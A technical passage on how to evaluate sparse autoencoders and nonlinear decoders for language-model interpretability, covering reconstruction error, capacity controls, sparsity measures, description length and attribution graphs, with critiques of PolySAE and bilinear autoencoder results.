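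Squared error weights every direction in activation space equally, but the model's later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes an earlier finding that SAE errors harm a language model's predictions more than random perturbations of the same length. In follow-up work, the difference disappeared when the random perturbation pointed from one real activation towards another. The effect of an error therefore depends on its direction as well as its length, which is a reason to report loss recovered alongside FVU.

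### What a flexible decoder can hide

Number the $N$ activations in a data set from 1 to $N$ in any order, and let the code be a single latent whose level is that number. A decoder with one hidden layer of $N-1$ ReLU units can then reproduce every activation exactly:

$$g(z) = x_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} v_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-k)$$

where $v_1 = x_2 - x_1$ and each later $v_k = x_{k+1} - 2x_k + x_{k-1}$. The error is zero, loss recovered is 1, and only one latent is active, but its level is an arbitrary serial number. An additive decoder couldn't do this, because with one latent its output never leaves a straight line.

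Testing on new text would expose this trick, since the serial numbers exist only for the old data, but it wouldn't expose a code that carries the right information in an unreadable form. For example, Dooms and colleagues trained bilinear autoencoders on a small Qwen 3.5 model. Each autoencoder has 8,192 latents, and each latent is a quadratic function of the same 1,024 coordinates. That many equations in 1,024 unknowns generally determine $x$ up to its sign, even if the matrices $W_i$ are random. A flexible enough decoder could therefore reconstruct unseen activations, up to sign, from meaningless latents.

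Dooms and colleagues warn of this danger when explaining why they chose quadratic latents over something more powerful. Unbounded expressivity, they write, "collapses to trivial solutions and defeats interpretation". They cite Sutter and colleagues (2025), whose paper *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* raises the related question of whether causal abstraction, matching a network's internals to a simpler algorithm, is enough for interpretability. Their own decoder avoids the problem because it is so limited. It adds up 8,192 fixed matrices in a space of 524,800 dimensions, so it can't copy its input even with every latent on. An ordinary SAE with 16,384 latents and 768 coordinates could copy its input without the sparsity constraint.

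The better a decoder could reconstruct inputs from a meaningless code, the weaker the evidence its low error gives that the latents are meaningful. Good latents also don't require good reconstruction. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, trained an encoder on images of digits with no decoder or reconstruction loss. A probe on its latents reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a standard SAE, though the comparison used few trials.

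### Controls for decoder capacity

The natural baseline for a nonlinear decoder is an additive SAE with the same number of parameters, the same L0 and the same number of training tokens. On GPT-2 Small, PolySAE has about 688,000 (2.7%) more parameters than the additive SAE. Each extra latent in an additive SAE adds 1,537 parameters (a reading direction, a decoder vector and a bias), so matching PolySAE would take about 448 more latents. This adjustment is small for PolySAE but could be large for a deep decoder.

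An evaluator can also keep the trained code and switch off the interaction terms, which in PolySAE means setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero. Doing only this overstates what the terms contribute, because the linear part was trained to work with them. For example, suppose one coordinate of the activation equals the product of two independent latents, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each equal to 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest. A quadratic decoder reproduces this coordinate exactly. With the quadratic term off, the mean squared error is 0.25, since the product is 1 on a quarter of the tokens. But an additive decoder refitted to the same code would output $(z_1+z_2)/2 - 1/4$, which is off by 1/4 on every token, for a mean squared error of 0.0625. If the two latents were always active together, the refitted decoder would have no error.

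The share of variance that only the interaction terms can explain is thus

$$\Delta = \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{additive, refitted}} - \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{full}}$$

with both decoders using the same code on held-out tokens. In the example it is one third. For a polynomial decoder, the refitted version should keep each latent's own squared and cubed terms, because these bend a latent's contribution without involving any other latent. Otherwise $\Delta$ counts them as interactions.

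The same comparison works for loss. Engels and colleagues added parts of the SAE error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the remaining loss gap closed. If the intact model has a loss of 3.0, the full reconstruction 3.2 and the refitted additive one 3.3, the interactions close a third of the gap that the additive decoder leaves. On the standard scale, with a loss of 10.0 for the destroyed activation, the same improvement raises loss recovered only from 0.957 to 0.971.

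To measure how much of a nonlinear decoder's improvement comes from capacity alone, one can train a linear and a nonlinear decoder on the code from a frozen encoder with random weights and the same $K$. Suppose that switching from the linear to the nonlinear decoder lowers FVU from 0.20 to 0.17 on the trained code and from 0.50 to 0.40 on the random code. The switch removes 15% of the error in the first case and 20% in the second, so the gain on the trained code is not evidence that the trained latents are the right parts to combine.

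Shuffling the code needs more care, because the result depends on what is shuffled. If the evaluator gives every latent a new position and retrains the decoder, the decoder learns the new positions and nothing has changed. If each token gets another token's code, the code has no information about the activation, and the held-out FVU should be about 1 for any decoder. This version detects leaks and memorised data but doesn't estimate capacity. A useful intermediate version shuffles the levels among each token's active latents, so the decoder still receives which latents fired but not how strongly each one did.

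### PolySAE's reconstruction figures

Koromilas and colleagues matched their SAEs on width, sparsity and training tokens, and measured reconstruction on held-out text. Each cell below gives the ordinary SAE's result first and PolySAE's second.

| Language model | Sparsifier | MSE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | TopK | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.993 → 0.993 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.993 → 0.993 |
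| | Matryoshka | 0.60 → 0.58 | 0.992 → 0.992 |
| Pythia-410M | TopK | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.971 → 0.970 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.973 → 0.971 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.969 → 0.972 |
| Pythia-1.4B | TopK | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.971 → 0.973 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.975 → 0.974 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.970 → 0.973 |
| Gemma-2-2B | TopK | 1.59 → 1.65 | 0.988 → 0.987 |
| | BatchTopK | 1.58 → 1.68 | 0.988 → 0.987 |
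| | Matryoshka | 1.69 → 1.64 | 0.987 → 0.987 |

PolySAE's error is higher in seven of the 12 configurations, equal in two and lower in three. All three improvements are with Matryoshka, perhaps because the ordinary Matryoshka SAEs have higher error and so more room to improve. But each figure comes from a single run, so the pattern may be due to chance. The figures for Pythia-410M are not very informative, because rounding to two decimals could hide almost any change between 0.03 and 0.04. For the other models, the differences are at most about 6%.

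Loss recovered never differs by more than 0.003 between the two decoders, and Koromilas and colleagues conclude that the small differences in error do no functional damage. But so little loss remains unrecovered that a difference of 0.003 isn't always small. For Pythia-410M, the unrecovered part fell by about a tenth with Matryoshka, from 0.031 to 0.028, and rose from 0.027 to 0.029 with BatchTopK. "Comparable" is a fair summary of these figures, but they don't show that the two decoders are equally good.

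The increase in error is odd because PolySAE's decoder contains the additive one as a special case. For any given encoder, PolySAE's lowest achievable training error is therefore no higher than the ordinary SAE's. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because even the GPT-2 Small version trained on 300 million tokens and has only about 26 million parameters. Most likely, training didn't find the best solution. PolySAE starts with its interaction terms on ($\lambda_2 = -0.5$, $\lambda_3 = 0.5$), corrects $U$ after every step to keep its columns orthonormal, and uses the same learning rate as the ordinary SAE.

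The ablation on GPT-2 Small also suggests that capacity doesn't limit PolySAE. A version of the decoder with 37.7 million parameters had an error of 0.58. The low-rank version, with 13.3 million, had an error of 0.53, close to the ordinary SAE's 0.52, and making the columns of $U$ orthonormal raised it to 0.55. Raising the interaction ranks above 64 didn't reduce the error either. Koromilas and colleagues take this as a sign that 64 dimensions are enough for the interactions, but it could equally mean that training fails to use more. One could test this by taking a trained ordinary SAE, adding interaction terms initialized to zero, and training it with and without those terms for the same number of further steps.

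PolySAE's capacity, then, has not produced a flattering reconstruction score that an evaluator would need to discount. But the score isn't evidence that the interaction terms help either, because the table compares whole systems that differ in both decoder and latents. PolySAE's encoder may have learned latents that are more recognisable but harder to rebuild activations from, with the interaction terms making up the difference, or the terms may do almost nothing. Koromilas and colleagues don't report the error with the terms off, the error from a random code, or the variance that the interactions explain. The first would be easy to measure with their public code.

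An average over all tokens could also hide the effect PolySAE is designed to produce. If interactions reduce error on compounds such as "Starbucks" but slightly increase it everywhere else, the overall MSE would barely change. Engels and colleagues found that large and small additive SAEs have high error on mostly the same tokens. Plotting PolySAE's error against the ordinary SAE's for each token would show whether PolySAE has high error on different tokens, and which ones.

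### Error in the product space

A bilinear autoencoder rebuilds $X = xx^{\top}$, so its error is a distance between matrices. Dooms and colleagues divide the squared distance by the squared size of $X$:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{X} - X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2} = \frac{z^{\top}Kz - 2\lVert z\rVert^2 + \lVert x\rVert^4}{\lVert x\rVert^4}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $K$ holds the dot product of every pair of latent matrices. Computing the right-hand side doesn't require building a matrix with a million entries. The denominator is a total size, not a variance, so the ratio isn't an FVU. If all activations share a large common component, a decoder that always returns the same matrix can score well below 1.

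Numbers on this scale run higher than errors on $x$. For an activation of length one and an SAE reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with squared error $s$, the error between $xx^{\top}$ and $\hat{x}\hat{x}^{\top}$ is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2\right)^2 + s\left(1+\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2$$

which is close to $2s$ when $\hat{x}$ has about the right length and $s$ is small. With $s = 0.2$ and a reconstruction of length one, $S$ is 0.38. A bilinear autoencoder with an error of 0.30 would look worse than this SAE on the raw figures, but it is better once both are on the same scale.

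Dooms and colleagues apply the exact formula to a TopK baseline with 32 active latents and to three versions of their model. In the atomic version, each latent is one squared dot product. A composite latent is a weighted sum of a few of these, and a fully quadratic latent can combine all of them. Across the even layers of Qwen 3.5, the quadratic version had the lowest error, followed by the composite and then the atomic version. Most versions beat the baseline at most layers. The ordering was the same on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, but all methods did much worse on Llama because its activations have twice as many coordinates and the dictionary stayed the same size.

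The comparison with the baseline favours the bilinear models in two ways. They were trained on the matrix error, while the SAE was trained to rebuild $x$. The SAE also uses only 32 active latents for each reconstruction, while bilinear latents are rarely exactly zero, so up to 8,192 of them can contribute. In their earlier paper, Dooms and Gauderis called such comparisons "subtle" and pointed out that bilinear latents have no hard cutoff.

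Each of the three versions allows everything the previous one does and more, so capacity alone would produce the ordering that Dooms and colleagues read as evidence that many concepts occupy several dimensions. A better test would compare the learned composite version with one whose latents each mix the same number of squares, chosen at random. If the learned groups gave a clearly lower error than the random ones, the grouping itself would have to matter.

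Dooms and colleagues don't report loss recovered. An evaluator who wants it can insert $\sqrt{\mu}\,v$ into the language model, where $\mu$ is the largest positive eigenvalue of $\hat{X}$ and $v$ is its unit eigenvector. The code doesn't record the sign of $x$, so the evaluator has to choose the sign of $v$ that agrees with the original activation, which makes the result an upper bound on what the code preserves. The evaluator should also report $\mu^2/\lVert\hat{X}\rVert_F^2$, which measures the share of the rebuilt matrix that the vector represents. When the two largest eigenvalues are equal, the inserted vector is arbitrary because any direction in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors fits equally well.

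### How much of the error is nonlinear

If additive SAEs leave only a little structure that a sum can't express, a nonlinear decoder has little to gain. Engels and colleagues give a way to put a rough number on it. They took public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, collected about 247,000 activations, and fitted a linear map $B$ from each activation to the SAE's error on it. Part of the error is a linear function of $x$, which suggests directions that the SAE has failed to learn. They call the rest nonlinear error, and measure it as

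$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; g(z) + Bx\big)$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variance explained on held-out activations.

The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. Taking half as a reasonable middle figure, an SAE with an FVU of 0.20 would have a nonlinear part of roughly 0.10. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, the nonlinear part stayed nearly constant as the dictionaries grew, while the linear part shrank. Both parts harmed the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the SAE trained on the nonlinear part left more variance unexplained than the one trained on the linear part (0.59 against 0.54), and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable.

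All this fits the view that a sum of fixed vectors can't represent some structure, but "nonlinear" here only means that no linear map from $x$ predicts the error, so noise can qualify. Suppose that along some direction the activation is a signal plus independent noise, the noise makes up a tenth of the variance, and the SAE reproduces the signal perfectly. The error is then the noise, and the best linear prediction of it from $x$ explains only 10% of its variance. The other 90% counts as nonlinear error even though the signal and noise simply add, and no decoder could remove it.

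The encoder could also cause nonlinear error. If a latent stays off when its feature is weak, it causes an error only at low feature levels, and that error is a nonlinear function of $x$ even if features combine additively. Engels and colleagues tested this by replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best code under the same decoder. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so the encoder is probably not the main cause.

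The estimate also isn't a strict limit on how much interaction terms could improve reconstruction. In the earlier example with two independent latents, an additive decoder could account for two thirds of the variance in their product. Some of the error that a nonlinear decoder would fix can therefore appear in the linear part.

PolySAE provides a later, more direct test on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which Engels and colleagues also examined. If half the error there came from products of two or three latents that the decoder could represent, PolySAE's MSE should have dropped sharply. It rose by 4% with TopK and 6% with BatchTopK, and fell by 3% with Matryoshka. This makes it less likely that products of latents account for most of the nonlinear error, but doesn't rule that out, because PolySAE limits its interactions to 128 dimensions per order and its training seems to fall short of what the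 decoder could do. The bilinear results can't settle the question because they concern the error on $xx^{\top}$ and a much denser code.

A cleaner test would freeze the ordinary SAE, so that differences in code or training can't affect the result. The evaluator fits a quadratic decoder to the nonlinear part of the SAE's error, using only products of pairs of active latents as inputs, and measures $R^2$ on new text. An $R^2$ of 0.3 would mean that pairwise interactions explain 30% of that part. Repeating the fit on the code of a random encoder, with its own error as the target, would show how much of the 30% to expect from any code.

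## Measuring sparsity

Low reconstruction error means little unless the code is also simple. The usual measure of simplicity is L0, the number of latents with a nonzero level on a token. An older measure, L1, adds up the sizes of the levels:

$$L_0(z) = \#\{i : z_i \neq 0\}, \qquad L_1(z) = \sum_i |z_i|$$

Each latent's contribution to L0 jumps from 0 to 1 when the latent switches on, so gradient descent can't minimise L0 directly, and many SAEs use an L1 penalty in training instead. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), which argues for the TopK rule, notes that the L1 penalty shrinks all positive activations and calls L1 an imperfect approximation of L0. For example, the codes (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) have the same L1, although the first uses four latents and the second uses one. L1 is also a poor measure for evaluation because it depends on the arbitrary scale of the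 latents.

With an additive decoder, L0 is also the number of terms in the sum. A reconstruction from 64 active latents is an offset plus 64 vectors, and each vector belongs to one labelled latent. Someone who wants to know where the reconstruction came from can sort the 64 vectors by length, read the labels and stop when the rest are too short to matter. L0 gives the length of this list, but it is only a partial measure of readability because it doesn't measure whether the labels are good. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words* makes this criticism of both L0 and mean squared error, since neither tests whether a latent distinguishes between the meanings of one word.

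### How many terms a reader faces

A polynomial decoder adds a term for every combination of active latents. With $n$ of them there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triples.

| Active latents | Pairs | Triples | Total with single latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 35 | 63 |
| 16 | 120 | 560 | 696 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 41,664 | 43,744 |
| 128 | 8,128 | 341,376 | 349,632 |

Seven active latents thus produce about as many terms as 64 do in an additive SAE. The table leaves out squares, cubes and products such as $z_i^2 z_j$. Including them brings the total for 64 latents to 47,904.

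Average L0 is a poor guide to the number of interaction terms when the number of active latents varies between tokens, as it does with BatchTopK. If half the tokens have 32 active latents and half have 96, the average L0 is 64. A token with 64 active latents has 41,664 triples, but the average number of triples across these tokens is 73,920. An evaluator should therefore count the terms on each token before averaging.

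PolySAE's low-rank decoder never computes the terms one by one. In all four of the configurations that Koromilas and colleagues used, the quadratic and cubic parts have the same rank $R$, so both work from the same short list of weighted sums $p_r$:

$$\lambda_2 y_2 + \lambda_3 y_3 = \sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(\lambda_2\, p_r^2\, c^{(2)}_r + \lambda_3\, p_r^3\, c^{(3)}_r\right), \qquad p_r = \sum_i z_i U_{ir}$$

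Here $c^{(2)}_r$ and $c^{(3)}_r$ are columns of the output matrices. Each $r$ is a shared mode, a fixed way for latents to combine. On GPT-2 Small, $R$ is 64, so the reconstruction is a sum over 64 latents and 64 modes, far fewer than 43,744 terms.

The modes are harder to interpret than the latents, though. PolySAE's training does not push $p_r$ to zero, so in general every mode is active on every token, and each one mixes all the active latents. Explaining the values of 64 modes with 64 latents takes 4,096 weights. Labeling the modes themselves would make them easier to use. This may be possible, because the orthonormal columns of $U$ remove the freedom to rotate the modes into one another, and an evaluator could study each mode once for the whole dictionary. Koromilas and colleagues instead label pairs and triples of latents, such as "star × coffee".

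The relevant count therefore depends on how the evaluator uses the dictionary. For a probe that reads only the code, L0 is enough. For an explanation that traces a reconstruction back to labelled latents and their interactions, the relevant count is the number of terms. The number of modes matters only once the modes have labels. A deep decoder has no list of terms, and its hidden units resemble modes because each mixes many latents.

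### Counting only what matters

Most of the 43,744 terms could be negligible. To find out, the evaluator multiplies out the decoder on a token, sorts the resulting vectors $t_1, t_2, \dots$ from longest to shortest, and counts how many of them it takes to reach a share $\tau$ of the reconstruction, say 90%:

$$N_\tau = \min\Big\{m : \big\lVert g(z) - b - \sum_{j \le m} t_j \big\rVert^2 \le (1-\tau)\,\lVert g(z) - b\rVert^2 \Big\}$$

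On GPT-2 Small, the full expansion has about 37 million numbers per token, so sampling a few hundred tokens is more practical than using the whole test set. If the interactions are weak, $N_{0.9}$ could be below 64 even for PolySAE, and the thousands of extra terms would hardly matter to a reader. Without measuring the interactions' share, we can't tell where PolySAE's $N_{0.9}$ falls between a few dozen and many thousands.

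Long terms that point in opposite directions complicate the count. They come early in the list even if they cancel, and they can move the partial sum close to the target and then away again. It is safer to count terms until the partial sum's error falls below the threshold and stays there. $N_\tau$ is also computed relative to the reconstruction, not the original activation, so a decoder with a large reconstruction error can still get a low count. Two dictionaries can be compared on $N_\tau$ only if they have the same reconstruction error.

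A measure that works for deep decoders too is the sparsity of contributions. Let $a_i$ be the length of latent $i$'s leave-one-out contribution, the change in the reconstruction when that latent goes to zero. The effective number of contributing latents is

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

$N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ equals L0 when all active latents contribute equally, and 1 when a single latent contributes everything. With four contributions of length 10 and 60 of length 0.5, it is 11.8, although L0 is 64. Rescaling a latent doesn't affect it if the decoder compensates. In a nonlinear decoder, a latent with a very low activation can still contribute a lot because another latent it interacts with has a high activation. A threshold on activations would miss this. But $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ doesn't count interaction terms, so it can be small even when the few latents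 that contribute most interact in many ways.

### Hoyer density

L0 is no use for a bilinear autoencoder, because its latents can be negative and are rarely exactly zero. Dooms and Gauderis train with a different measure, the Hoyer density of a list $f$ of $n$ numbers:

$$H(f) = \frac{\lVert f\rVert_1 / \lVert f\rVert_2 - 1}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

The numerator compares the sum of the absolute values with the square root of the sum of squares. $H$ is 0 when only one entry is nonzero and 1 when all entries have the same size. It doesn't depend on signs or require a cutoff, which suits bilinear latents. Dooms and Gauderis chose Hoyer density because it doesn't change when all the activations shrink by the same factor. An L1 penalty is lowest when every activation is zero, so it shrinks latents and can leave some of them permanently off.

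The density $H$ is easy to misread. Dooms and Gauderis state that a list with $k$ nonzero entries scores at most $k/n$, but the formula gives a maximum of $(\sqrt{k}-1)/(\sqrt{n}-1)$. If 82 of 8,192 entries are nonzero, $k/n$ is 0.01 but the maximum density is 0.09. A reader relying on the stated bound would wrongly conclude from a density of 0.09 that at least 9% of the entries were nonzero. Converting the density to an effective number of entries, $(1 + H(\sqrt{n}-1))^2$, makes it clearer. This is the formula for $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ with the entries' sizes in place of the contribution lengths. High densities can also mislead, because normally distributed numbers score about 0.8 rather than 1, even though they aren't sparse in any useful sense.

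Dooms and Gauderis calculate the density for one latent across all tokens in a batch, whereas L0 counts the latents that fire on one token. The two measures can give opposite results. If 100 latents all fire on the same token and nowhere else, each has a density of 0, the sparsest possible, but explaining that token takes all 100. An evaluator should therefore also calculate the density across latents on each token, first multiplying each level by the size of its matrix $W_i$, because the ratio only cancels a factor that all entries share.

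In their later paper, Dooms and colleagues subtract a learned offset $b_i$ from each latent before calculating its density. A latent that is at 5 on most tokens and at 0 on a few then counts as sparse, even though it adds $5W_i$ to most reconstructions. This is fair for a decoder that sums matrices, because the part that never changes can move into one constant matrix:

$$\sum_i z_i W_i = \sum_i b_i W_i + \sum_i (z_i - b_i) W_i$$

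In a polynomial decoder, the same shift also changes the decoder directions of other latents. Writing $z_i = b_i + u_i$ for each latent expands the product $z_i z_j$ into four terms, and two of them, $b_i u_j$ and $u_i b_j$, cause this change.

Dooms and colleagues also argue that quadratic latents are sparse by nature. They prove that, for a random activation of length one and a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, $(w^{\top}x)^2$ exceeds the threshold far less often than $w^{\top}x$ does. At $\tau = 1/2$ and 1,024 dimensions, they give the ratio of the two frequencies as about $10^{-56}$. But squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so the same threshold is stricter for the squared latent. If the threshold for $w^{\top}x$ is $\sqrt{\tau}$ instead, the squared latent fires exactly twice as often, since it responds to both signs. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that bilinear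 codes are sparse, and the measured density on real activations is more informative.

### Description length

Dooms and colleagues call minimum description length the natural way to measure the complexity of a class of features. They cite Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), whose *Interpretability as Compression* reconsiders SAE explanations in these terms. The description length of a dataset is the number of bits needed to rebuild its activations to a set precision. In its simplest two-part form it is

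$$\mathrm{DL} = L(\text{decoder}) + \sum_n \Big[ L(z_n) + L\big(x_n - g(z_n)\big) \Big]$$

where $L$ is a length in bits. The decoder appears once, while every token adds the cost of its code and of the remaining error.

For a TopK code, the evaluator has to specify which $K$ of the $m$ latents are on, and then the level of each one at $q$ bits:

$$L(z) = \log_2\binom{m}{K} + Kq$$

With 16,384 latents, $K = 64$ and 8 bits per level, this comes to 600 + 512 = 1,112 bits per token. One more active latent would add about 16 bits. The 8-bit choice should be checked for each decoder, because multiplying latents can amplify rounding errors in their levels.

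The serial-number code from the discussion of reconstruction had an L0 of 1 and no error, but its description length is high because its decoder stores roughly one vector per token. Writing down the decoder takes about as many bits as writing down the activations.

PolySAE's interaction parameters take comparatively few bits to store. On GPT-2 Small, the decoder's extra 688,000 parameters take 11 million bits at 16 bits each, or 0.04 bits per token over the 300 million training tokens. If they let PolySAE reach the same error with one fewer active latent, it would save 400 times that many bits.

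At $K = 64$, however, the reported errors mostly point the other way. If the errors are normally distributed and equally large in all $d$ coordinates, going from one mean squared error to another changes the description length by

$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{new}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{old}}}$$

bits per token. On GPT-2 Small with TopK, switching to PolySAE adds about 31 bits in this way, as much as two more active latents would. With BatchTopK it adds about 10 bits, though rounding in the reported errors could account for all of that, and with Matryoshka it saves about 19.

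The thousands of pair and triple terms add only their defining parameters to the description length, because the decoder can compute the terms from the code. A person can't do this as easily. Description length is therefore a good test of whether a dictionary compresses the activations, but the number of terms is a better test of whether a person can follow one reconstruction.

Measuring description length also requires a fixed way to write down the decoder. According to Dooms and colleagues, one advantage of bilinear autoencoders is that their description length is well defined, which is rare for nonlinear operations. An evaluator can always count a deep decoder's parameters, but two networks that compute the same function can have very different parameter counts.

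### A comparison by hand

Suppose an additive dictionary and a quadratic dictionary both exactly reconstruct an activation whose ten coordinates all equal 1. The additive dictionary uses six latents, four of which supply two coordinates each and two of which supply one each. The quadratic dictionary uses four latents, each with value 1. Each latent supplies one coordinate, and each of the six pairs of latents supplies one of the remaining six.

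To calculate the description length, suppose every token follows this pattern with different latents, and both dictionaries have 100 latents and use 8 bits per level and 16 bits per parameter. The additive decoder has 1,000 parameters. The quadratic decoder also has a separate vector for each of its 4,950 pairs, so it has 50,500 parameters.

| Measure | Additive | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 6 | 4 |
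| Effective number of contributing latents | 5.9 | 4 |
| Terms in total | 6 | 10 |
| Terms for 90% of the reconstruction | 5 | 9 |
| Bits per token over 10,000 tokens | 80 | 135 |
| Bits per token over 100,000 tokens | 78 | 62 |

The quadratic dictionary has a lower L0 but needs almost twice as many terms. Its code saves 24 bits per token, but its decoder takes 792,000 more bits, so its total description is shorter only after about 33,000 tokens. An evaluator who reports description length therefore has to state the number of tokens too.

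### Comparing whole curves

Sparsity and error trade off against each other, so a single pair of values isn't enough to judge a design. It is better to train each design at several values of $K$, such as 16, 32, 64 and 128, with the same width and training tokens. The evaluator then calculates error and every sparsity measure on the same held-out tokens and plots error against each measure separately. Each plot has one curve per design, and designs can be compared fairly by the value of the measure at which their curves reach a given error. Description length already includes the error, so for that measure the evaluator should plot total bits against $K$ and compare the lowest points of the curves.

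*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* compares TopK and ReLU SAEs in two plots. With 32,768 latents and varying L0, TopK had a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error than ReLU, and was comparable to Gated SAEs. With L0 fixed at 128, TopK's error fell faster than ReLU's as the dictionary grew. Both plots are useful because a design can do well at one width but gain little from a larger dictionary.

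Curves of FVU against $K$ can also cross, so which design does better can depend on the $K$ tested. Suppose an additive SAE has an FVU of 0.30 at $K = 16$, 0.16 at $K = 64$ and 0.12 at $K = 128$, and a quadratic one has 0.26, 0.16 and 0.13. The quadratic SAE has the lower FVU at $K = 16$, the two are equal at $K = 64$, and the additive SAE has the lower FVU at $K = 128$.

Changing the horizontal axis can then reverse the result. If every pair matters, the quadratic SAE has $(K+1)/2$ times as many terms as latents, so its curve moves to the right, and further at higher $K$. At $K = 16$, it has 136 terms and an FVU of 0.26, while the additive SAE reaches an FVU of 0.12 with 128 terms. $N_{0.9}$ is a better axis than the raw count because the curve hardly moves if few pairs matter.

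### PolySAE's sparsity sweep

To test whether modelling interactions allows sparser codes, Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE and ordinary SAEs at a range of $K$ and at widths from about 2,000 to 16,000 latents, then compared their mean F1 on sparse probing. PolySAE scored higher at every $K$, its lead grew with $K$, and its results varied less with width. They conclude that PolySAE can compete with ordinary SAEs while using many fewer active latents and a smaller dictionary.

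The conclusion requires a comparison across different values of $K$, for example showing that PolySAE at $K = 32$ matches an ordinary SAE at $K = 64$. A lead at equal $K$ implies such a match only if the ordinary SAE's F1 rises with $K$. If its F1 is flat or falling, adding active latents wouldn't help it catch up, and PolySAE's lead would be unrelated to sparsity. The lead is also smallest at low $K$, so the evidence is weakest for the sparsest codes.

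F1 can't show whether 32 PolySAE latents preserve as much of the activation as 64 ordinary ones, because the probe reads only one latent. Koromilas and colleagues report reconstruction error only at $K = 64$, where PolySAE's was usually the same as or slightly higher than the ordinary SAE's. This gives no reason to think PolySAE could match the ordinary SAE with fewer latents. The range they show covers different widths but not different training seeds, and Chanin found that one-latent probing results vary a lot between seeds.

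The result is still useful for choosing $K$. PolySAE leads in probing at more than one value of $K$ and more than one width, so an evaluator who wants latents that match known concepts has some freedom to set $K$ lower. At $K = 32$, there would be 496 pairs and 4,960 triples, about an eighth as many interaction terms as at $K = 64$. Repeating the sweep and plotting FVU against both $K$ and $N_{0.9}$ would show how much reconstruction quality is lost at lower $K$.

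## Dividing a reconstruction among latents

An evaluator who has counted the terms of a reconstruction may still want to know how much of it each latent supplied. With an additive decoder this is plain bookkeeping, because latent $i$ always adds $z_i d_i$. Often the thing to explain is a single number computed from the activation, such as the score of a probe. If that number is the dot product with a readout direction $p$, it splits into

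$$p\cdot x = p\cdot b + \sum_i z_i\,(d_i\cdot p) + p\cdot\big(x-g(z)\big)$$

The last term comes from the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. Every other term comes from the offset or from a single latent. Suppose "star" is at 2 along the first axis, "coffee" is at 3 along the second, and $p = (1, 2, 0)$. Star's share is $2 \times 1 = 2$ and coffee's is $3 \times 2 = 6$, for a total of 8. Researchers call this linear attribution. It requires no choice of method, and a latent's share doesn't depend on which other latents are active.

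### Attribution graphs and links between latents

Attribution graphs rely on this property. Such a graph is a map of how a language model processed one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the model's outputs, and each edge shows how much one node contributed to the input of a later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, drew such graphs for an 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If we ignore that their latents write to several layers at once, the edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

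$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\,(d_s\cdot p_t), \qquad p_t = J e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the direction that latent $t$'s encoder reads and the matrix $J$ translates it back through the layers in between. So each edge is a linear attribution along a readout direction, and the edges into a latent sum to its input before the threshold.

The neurons of the language model's MLP blocks, each with its own nonlinearity, sit between one layer's latents and the next layer's. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) points out that an SAE latent is typically a combination of very many neurons, so a circuit traced through those neurons becomes unmanageably large. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the neurons with sparse latents that predict the MLP's output from its input. Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders and also froze the attention patterns and normalisation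 factors at their values on the prompt, which they say makes attribution "a well-defined, principled operation". The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold inside each latent.

A nonlinear decoder makes the edges between latents nonlinear again. In the toy example from the first section, star at 2 and coffee at 3 gave the reconstruction (2, 3, 3), where the last 3 came from their interaction. A later latent that reads along the third axis would receive an input of 3, yet its edges from star and coffee, calculated from their decoder directions, would both be zero. Counting the missing 3 as error would mislabel something the SAE reconstructed correctly, and it would also distort comparisons between dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues score a graph's completeness by how much of the nodes' input comes from sources other than errors (0.80 for their 10-million-latent dictionary), so a nonlinear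 dictionary would lose points for every interaction it reconstructed correctly.

One repair is to give each active pair and triple its own node, which on GPT-2 Small would add 43,680 nodes per token before pruning. A more compact repair uses PolySAE's 64 shared modes as nodes. Latent $i$'s edge into mode $r$ is $z_i U_{ir}$, and these edges sum exactly to the mode's weighted sum of latents, $s_r$. The mode then squares and cubes $s_r$ and writes the results along its two output columns. All edges are linear again because the nonlinearity is now inside a node, as a latent's threshold is. However, nobody has labelled the modes, so a path from "coffee" to a later "Starbucks" latent would pass through unnamed nodes.

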